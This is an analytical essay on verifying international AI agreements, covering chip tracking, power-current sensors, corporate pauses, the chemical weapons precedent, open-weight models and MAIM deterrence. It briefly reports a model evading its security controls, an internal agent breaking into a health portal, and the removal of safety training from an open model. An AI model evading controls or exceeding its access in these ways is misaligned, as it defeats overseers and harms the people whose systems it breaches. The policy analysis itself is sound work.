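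*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres look difficult to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a related problem in the 1980s, when it concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. After that failure, it began to assess everything it knew about a country.

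### Training runs

Even in a known data centre, an inspector cannot tell what the chips are computing by looking at them. Under most plans, the operator would therefore declare what the chips are doing, and verifiers would check that the declaration is true and that nothing else is running.

To check the first point, a developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a stretch of the training at random, repeat it on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Nobody has yet shown that this method is both secure and efficient for very large models.

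Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a sensor clamped to the power cable of a single Nvidia chip. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering users, and trained a detector on those recordings alone. The detector then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

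The result is encouraging because the detector needed no examples of cheating, but Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and his simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. If an operator secretly ran training while inspectors made their first recordings, the detector could miss later training, so inspectors would have to control that first step closely.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster of chips and the outside world. This would require fewer devices than putting sensors on every chip, but would not show whether the declared work complied with a treaty.

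In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine verification methods into six largely independent layers. The technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could give meaningful evidence, but that states could probably get around the technical ones until research advances much further. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on employees who dare to speak up.

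### Weights, algorithms and deployed copies

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model with a trillion of them takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the file and check later that a developer was using the same model. They could also watch an operator delete the file, but they couldn't rule out another copy. Baker and colleagues mention one possible safeguard, in which developers would encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips could read them.

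Algorithms, the methods developers use to train models, are even harder to inspect because a researcher can carry one in her head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research itself. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work. Better algorithms also weaken the other checks, because a developer who needs less computation can train a dangerous model at a smaller site.

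Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. Inspectors could test a company's public service, but Baker and colleagues note that this would miss secret uses, such as a cyberattack unit running its own copy of the model. They add that a dishonest operator might recognize the test and change the answers. Their proposals cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Power sensors would probably miss a small deployment, although features inside chips or devices on the network might detect it.

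### What exists and what is on paper

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. The table gives some of the grades.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspection of data centres, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use |
| Near term | Chip registries, location checks by timed signals |
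| Needs research | Counters on chips that report how much computation they do, replay of training records, secure reporting of a chip's work |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

The methods a treaty most needs are among the least mature. Existing chips already count their operations to help engineers find faults, but an owner could tamper with the figures. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure counter, which would then take four more years to become widespread enough for verification.

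### Inspection and secrets

McNamara compares tracking chips with tracking weapons-grade uranium. The comparison works for counting, but uranium's composition also gives some indication of its purpose. Most power stations use uranium with less than 5 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Chips have no such mark, and the same machine can help design a medicine or a cyberweapon, so an inspector who wants to know its purpose has to look at the work it is doing.

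That work includes the most valuable secrets of the companies and armed forces involved, such as model weights, training methods, customers' data and military plans. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a state. Even in 1987, when the weapons were in fields and factories, Washington would not accept Soviet inspectors everywhere on its territory. A full register of data centres would also show a rival what to bomb or sabotage.

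The neutron detector suggests a way to verify restraint, since it let inspectors check one fact while revealing little else. The electric current sensor comes close to this because it never reads the model or its data. Baker and colleagues suggest small, jointly guarded computer clusters where the two sides would analyse sensitive records and release only the conclusion. Both would have to trust the equipment. That is easier with a simple sensor than with a security feature built into an American-designed chip, which Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect. Some proposed features could also switch chips off remotely, and Ansari expects many states to reject any system that gives one government that power.

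### Treaties and the speed of AI

The INF talks opened in November 1981 and produced a treaty in December 1987, with a break of more than a year after the Soviet walkout. AI changes much faster than missiles did. One common measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both put its doubling time at about four months. If a measure doubled at that rate throughout six years of talks, the sum would be:

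- 6 years × 12 = 72 months
- 72 ÷ 4 = 18 doublings
- 2¹⁸ = 262,144

A system that could do one-hour tasks when the diplomats first met would be able to do 262,144-hour tasks, or about 130 years of full-time work, by the time they signed.

This illustrates the difference in pace and is not a forecast. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Doubling every seven months would produce about a 1,250-fold increase over six years, while doubling every year would produce a 64-fold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, and task length does not measure danger directly. The time needed to reach a treaty also varies. The superpowers finished the INF Treaty about nine months after Gorbachev separated it from missile defence, but other agreements took longer. McNamara puts the time from the first nuclear weapons to a working Non-Proliferation Treaty at about 25 years.

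Supporters of agreements reply that a treaty can limit inputs that governments can count, such as chips, electricity or the computation in a training run, without having to describe what AI can do, and that the parties can revise the limits on a schedule. The European Union's AI Act already works partly this way. It places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and lets officials change that threshold, although Ansari notes that it has no automatic formula for doing so.

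The reply is right that the parties could easily revise a treaty's limit, but a lower limit would be harder to enforce. Suppose that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ to give the same protection. The hidden site with 10,000 chips would then need 36 days to exceed the limit instead of 290, so the parties would need better inspectors to enforce it.

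Gan models a related difficulty for a pause in AI development. The two countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could catch up, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it cheated at the start, but fewer than six if it cheated after two years. Both countries would find the agreement worthwhile for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would stay worthwhile for almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, it would never be worthwhile.

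Gan presents these figures as a scenario and does not estimate either country's real abilities. The model also leaves out the harm of exposing secrets, which would make monitoring less worthwhile. Its clock runs because the number of chips keeps growing, and this strengthens the supporters' case for limiting inputs. A treaty that also capped new chips would slow the clock, and such a cap is easier to check than most alternatives because the supply chain is concentrated.

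Verification equipment may take longer to develop than an agreement takes to negotiate. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy, about as long as the INF talks or longer. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely on inspectors, satellites, informants and sensors fitted to the chips they already have.

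## How do private developers and commercial gains change the problem?

Inspectors can check a promise of restraint only if it comes from someone with the power to keep it. For nuclear missiles, that was the government. Private companies built many American missiles, and one of them, Hercules, owned the plant at Magna where Soviet inspectors lived outside the gate. But the government was their only customer, and it owned every missile and decided how many to buy. Once Reagan had given up the Pershing II, its maker could not sell it to anyone else.

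Frontier developers sell to millions of people and businesses, raise money from private investors, and decide for themselves what to train next. If a government promises restraint in AI, these companies therefore have to carry out that promise at their own expense.

### Who can promise restraint?

An American president can withdraw a missile by giving an order, but Congress has passed no law that lets him stop a company from training a dangerous model. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked on 30 November 2026 for the government to have the power to halt development temporarily for safety reasons. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, companies may decline to show the government their models before release. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

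The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company heads signed on 29 September 2026, is more detailed but has no more legal force. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended without signing. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the terms. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that monitoring. It also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor and to set up a committee of independent directors to receive the reports.

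Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The accord would do little to reassure a foreign government. It sets no limit on what a company may train or how fast. The auditors report to the company's board, so officials in Beijing would learn only what the companies chose to publish. Earlier promises like these also depended on who was president. Fifteen American companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). Biden built an executive order on those commitments, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in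 office.

The value of voluntary promises also depends on the least careful company that makes them. Suppose a foreign government thinks that each of six companies is 90 per cent likely to show restraint, and that each decides independently. The chance that all six show restraint is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. In the first example of common security, restraint was worthwhile if the rival was at least 50 per cent likely to show it too, so 53 per cent is barely enough. If each company is 85 per cent likely to show restraint, the chance that all six do falls to about 38 per cent. Real companies also watch one another, so a single defection could tempt the rest to defect.

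The government lacks the legal power to impose a slower pace, and the companies cannot easily agree on one themselves. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, whatever their motive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and thinks they will need government support.

American states have acted faster than Congress to regulate AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a dispute in Washington over whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. State laws are of limited use in a bargain with China, because a state cannot make a treaty and Congress could override its laws.

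Chinese regulators already make companies register and test their models, so the government could probably impose a limit on its developers by order, while an equivalent American promise would need an act of Congress. If Sacks is right, American officials would then have to trust a Chinese promise that they could not check.

Leaving the promises to companies also lets them decide how much danger other people should accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over this decision by invoking an arms race with China. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should then decide whether to accept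 it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. No legislature has set a comparable figure for AI.

### What restraint costs

The Palme Commission could argue that restraint saved money, since warheads earn nothing. Its members calculated how much aid for poor countries a small cut in military budgets would pay for. But a country that holds back AI gives up sales and tax revenue, and perhaps new medicines. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

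The sums involved are very large, although some of the best-known figures are unconfirmed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports how much Anthropic raised by selling shares on Nasdaq, in the biggest such listing in history. Reuters reported Anthropic's revenue in August, citing one source, and Axios reported OpenAI's in September, citing unnamed people. Basu mentions the funding that OpenAI was reportedly seeking. The Financial Times tallied the spending plans of the four largest technology companies.

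| Figure | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Money Anthropic raised on 19 November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Completed sale of shares |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Unconfirmed, from one source |
| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, late September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unconfirmed, from unnamed sources |
| New funding OpenAI was seeking in late September 2026 | At least $30 billion, valuing it at about $1.4 trillion | Unconfirmed |
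| Investment planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | The companies' own plans after their first-quarter results |

Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds revenue from the past twelve months. The investment figure covers more than AI, but it equals more than a quarter of global military spending in 2024.

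Fast growth makes relative gains matter more, because a short delay leaves a lasting gap. Suppose two companies have equal revenue that doubles every six months, and one of them loses six weeks. It then earns about 15 per cent less than its rival (2^(−6/26) ≈ 0.85) for as long as both keep growing at that rate. If revenue grew by 5 per cent a year instead, the gap would be about half a per cent. The company in front can also spend the extra revenue on more chips, which may widen its lead.

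Governments make a similar calculation about their countries. Trump judged a safety rule by its effect on relative gains when he cancelled the signing of his executive order in May. He explained to reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

Carelessness can also cost developers money. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would delay its own share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic's shares rose the day it announced a training delay, by more than 10 per cent according to The Business Times, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approve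 of caution.

Liability law also gives companies a reason to be careful. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This incentive works for disasters of moderate size. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars could in principle pay for. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its shareholders would keep all the profit from a successful race while bearing only part of the losses from the worst outcome.

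### A race inside one country

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

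Anthropic's new position can be defended by the Palme Commission's own reasoning, because the Commission never asked one superpower to hold back alone. In Katzke and Futerman's table, a state that cooperates while its rival races gets 0, the worst result. But Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise without getting a matching promise from its competitors. The condition it added will also rarely require a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart.

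Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei also thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By these estimates, American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies. If a law made all American developers wait six weeks, none would fall behind the others, and the country would lose a modest part of its lead. It would lose a larger part if the lead over China is smaller than Amodei thinks, and Moonshot's models suggest that it may be.

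OpenAI has complained about the same uncertainty that troubles rival states. In a 30 November statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, although Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had supported Amodei's call for a slower pace.

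Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, reached a similar conclusion after consulting more than 200 experts for SIPRI. They found that the largest companies routinely try to prevent misuse of their models, but do so inconsistently, and some are more open about their methods than others. Smaller firms commonly said that harmful uses of their products were rarely a top priority. Boulanin and colleagues call managing AI risks a collective action problem, in which each company is tempted to leave the cost to others, and they want governments to set common minimum standards.

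Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. The effect is plausible, since a few thousand specialists have unusual bargaining power, but his evidence is his own experience of recruiting. He also acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The critic thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even Anthropic's own standards fall far short of what superintelligence would need.

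### Letters, essays and pauses in 2026

Some people in the industry have nevertheless tried to slow it down. In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees cannot commit their companies to anything, but they can embarrass them or leave. Amodei took up the letter's phrase in his 12 September essay.

He said he had changed his mind about the need to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic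 governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would be very valuable, because researchers can learn things from current models that they could not learn from weaker ones.

Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later qualified this, saying that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a product, but it would not reassure a rival government, which cares about what exists in the laboratory. It would not prevent loss of control either, since the agent that broke into the Australian health portal was an internal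 model. Trump rejected a slowdown, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The pauses are stronger evidence than the statements because OpenAI gave something up by pausing. In August it stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got past its security controls, and later described the "real competitive cost" of pausing. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

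On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and the company would extend it if its safeguards were not good enough by then. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period during which a new model that advances the frontier may not help to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

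The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems could be allowed to become, with the limits rising as safeguards improved. It suggested judging when a model had reached a limit by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It also promised to publish its own progress on this measure. Publishing these results could serve companies in the way that advance notice of military exercises serves armies. But the companies would first have to agree on the same test text, and outsiders would need a way to check the results.

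Critics doubt how much these steps slow AI development. The Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models, and that Anthropic had released two earlier in November. Smaller experiments also continued during its training delay. thezvi finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright. Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. This leaves open whether he would want a pause that China joined, a question thezvi asks him to answer.

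Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that rules for companies with many lawyers will let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The complaint about officials is hard to dismiss, because they could use a power to stop any model to favour some companies over others. The complaint about companies writing the rules applies less to Amodei's own plan, which would have government agencies or licensed independent bodies do the testing and would leave companies open to lawsuits even if they complied.

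The pauses show that companies will accept delays of a few weeks without being sure that their rivals will do the same, but no company has yet accepted a delay of several months without that assurance.

### What the chemical industry accepted

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the closest precedent for a treaty that reaches into private industry. It bans chemical weapons completely, but many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol goes into ballpoint ink and textile dyes, and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Factories use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. The negotiators therefore sorted chemicals into three lists by how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. A company must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical such as phosgene, and above 200 tonnes international inspectors may visit. Inspectors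 from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague make more than 200 visits to commercial sites in most years.

Only governments can join the convention, so it requires each member to pass laws that bind the people and companies on its territory. This takes time even when the government is willing. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants began in 2000.

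Chemical companies had several reasons to accept all this. Nerve gas had no civilian market, so the ban cost them almost nothing, and they did not want the public to associate them with nerve gas. They took part in the negotiations and let officials try out inspections at their plants. In return they obtained rules to protect trade secrets, including the right to cover equipment or limit what inspectors see, as long as the company shows compliance in some other way. They also stood to lose exports if their country stayed out, because countries in the treaty had to stop trading certain chemicals with those outside it. The American industry association estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join, and it lobbied senators to approve the treaty.

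Parts of this would carry over to AI. A limit on computation could exempt smaller firms, as the tonnage limits did. Market access could again reward countries that join. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI already wants common standards, so that companies that take time over safety do not fall behind faster competitors. Frontier developers have also begun to worry about public opinion of their industry, as chemical companies did.

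The main difference from chemical weapons control is that a frontier AI developer's most dangerous product is usually its newest and most valuable one, whereas a chemical company could give up nerve gas and go on selling plastics. Inspectors at a chemical plant can also look for a forbidden substance without learning how the company makes its other products, but a similar inspection is much harder to arrange with AI.

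Governments also wanted less from chemical weapons than they want from AI. By 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop producing them and destroy most of their stocks. Even so, negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva took from 1980 to 1992. Inspecting companies does not restrain a government that has decided to cheat, and the gravest violations since then have come from governments such as Syria's, which went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

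### Models that nobody can recall

A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can correct the model, refuse dangerous customers or switch it off, but it can do none of this once it has published the weights and others have copied them. Users of models with published weights, called open or open-weight models, can also remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200 and left its general abilities intact.

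An arms treaty can require the destruction of missiles because governments know roughly where they are, but an AI agreement could not require the same of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It could only forbid the publication of new models, so those released before then would remain available to terrorists and to governments that never signed. Boulanin and colleagues add that the open release of very capable models could affect how countries compete in military technology.

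Open models have some advantages for common security. A rival can download the weights and test what they can do, which removes some of the uncertainty that worries Kreps. Publication also gives no country a lasting lead, because everybody gets the same model. Outside researchers can look for flaws in the model or, like Hugging Face's staff, use it to investigate an attack. However, openness also helps anyone who wants to misuse the model.

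Chinese companies are central to this problem because many of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the weights of their leading models. Foreign customers can then run the models on their own computers, which suits companies that have too few advanced chips to serve those customers. If Amodei is right about the American lead, a Chinese company may publish a model close to today's best closed American ones within a year. A pause by American companies alone would delay more dangerous models, but it would do little to prevent misuse once a comparable open model appeared.

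No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and Chinese companies have reason to be wary of American calls to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on technology exports, including AI chips. He is asking American companies to rely on one another's restraint while American law keeps Chinese companies behind. The Palme Commission rejected that kind of superiority. Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

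Amodei can answer that democracies would be unwise to give up their lead to a government they cannot check. But a ban on publishing powerful models would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, which mostly sell access instead. China would probably want something in return, most obviously chips. Sheehan wants to keep that trade out of the talks.

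## Would deterrence suit AI better than common security?

An agreement on AI needs a willing rival, as well as laws and inspectors that may take years to put in place. A government can try to restrain its rival sooner by threatening it. The best-known proposal for doing this with AI takes its name and part of its reasoning from mutual assured destruction.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper came out.

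*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from what a government would fear if its rival came close to superintelligence. If the rival lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. If the rival kept control, it might find a way around nuclear deterrence and dictate terms. Either way, the government would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. The government could start by covertly interfering with training runs, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres, and strike them with missiles as a last resort.

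The clearest trigger for this is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. Having good AI would not be enough. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call such a recursion the most plausible way to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and add that it could also lead to loss of control.

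Supporters of deterrence expect stability without trust because neither government has to believe the other's promises, only that the other can find and damage a large AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is already possible because data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To keep deterrence stable, governments would discuss in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to seek dominance.

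MAIM works earlier than its nuclear model, because a state acts before the rival has attacked anyone.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM | Common security in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Nuclear retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a rival's AI project succeeds | Existing nuclear deterrence, as a temporary measure |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its population | Its data centres | Its population, until disarmament |
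| Use of agreements | Preserving each side's ability to retaliate | Clarifying the triggers, later verifying limits | Cutting arms and reassuring the rival |

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Early-warning systems can detect a missile attack within minutes, but Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI offers no such signal. If the United States enlarged its training runs gradually, China might never see an obvious moment to object.

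In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage the project. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms do not show up in satellite images. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that a government cannot easily tell whether foreign spies want to measure its progress or steal its technology.

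Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

Ambiguity can deter an attack on a power grid because both sides would recognize the attack once it happened. A recursion may be harder to recognize, because companies already use AI to help build its successors and may move gradually from assisted to autonomous research. A foreign government would have to know how much of the work people still did, which it could not learn by counting chips.

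### Would sabotage work?

In RAND's main criticism of MAIM, published in March 2025, Mazarr and two colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild data centres, move a training run elsewhere or spread it over many sites. A cyberattack might therefore delay the project without ending it.

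RAND's critics also argued that being sabotaged would leave a country about as badly off as stopping voluntarily, since it would lose its programme in both cases. How badly off it would be affects whether the threat of sabotage deters it. In the earlier example of a race with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state gets 7 on average if it races alone and 4 if both sides hold back. Suppose its rival stops the project with probability *s*. If sabotage leaves the racer with 0, racing is worth 7(1 − *s*), which is less than 4 once *s* exceeds about 43 per cent. If sabotage only returns both sides to 4, racing is worth 7 − 3*s*. This is more than 4 unless sabotage is certain to succeed, so the state still has reason to race.

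Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Heavy protection would also reveal the state's intentions to rivals. This is a good argument that threats can slow a race, but it doesn't show that they can prevent one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. States would lose the mild early steps that are supposed to keep the system orderly.

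### Would it start a war?

The RAND critics feared that each government would watch the other's laboratories with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and might attack by mistake. Even a cyberattack could bring a much larger response than the attacker expected. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the first Trump administration declared in 2018 that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry might not be enough to prevent an attack. Karl Mueller, another of the RAND critics, notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for greater damage to its opponent's.

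Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics blame MAIM for a danger that comes from the race. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, and that frightened governments would attack with less warning if they had never discussed the steps of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They are right that Chinese leaders could fear an American superintelligence whether or not anyone had written a doctrine about it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both have them.

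In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans get there first, then copy their work and put it to better use.

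The same example shows roughly when a government would carry out the threat. A government that does nothing while its rival races expects a payoff of −2. Suppose sabotage always works and restores a payoff of 4, but has a probability *q* of starting a war as bad as the AI catastrophe (−20). The expected payoff from sabotage is then 4 − 24*q*, which is better than −2 if *q* is below 25 per cent. If sabotage works only half the time, *q* must be below about 14 per cent. A government unsure of both its weapons and its rival's reaction would probably hold back, and the rival could guess this.

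In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney put numbers on his own doubts:

- He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

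Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible. He also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might wrongly think it was bluffing.

### Winning first and bargaining afterwards

Others would rather win the AI race than accept a balance of threats. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, calls American leadership in AI essential to national security and global stability. In the 2024 essay where he wrote of an "eternal 1991", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain the lead and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their cooperation.

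The best argument for this strategy is that a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be first, while a country that is two months ahead cannot. A lead also lets democratic governments set the terms of any later agreement, which matters if they are right that an authoritarian state would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. Wildeford and Delaney consider a version in which the United States hardens its data centres, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation for sabotage. They think this is risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm understandings between the two sides.

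A lead in AI gives its holder more time for safety work only if the lead lasts and the holder uses it for that purpose. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that the two countries had reason to collaborate because DeepSeek's R1 matched recent American reasoning models. Wildeford and Delaney estimated the gap at about six months in 2025 and thought China could very probably steal a model if it wanted to. Competition among American companies would also leave them little of that time for safety work.

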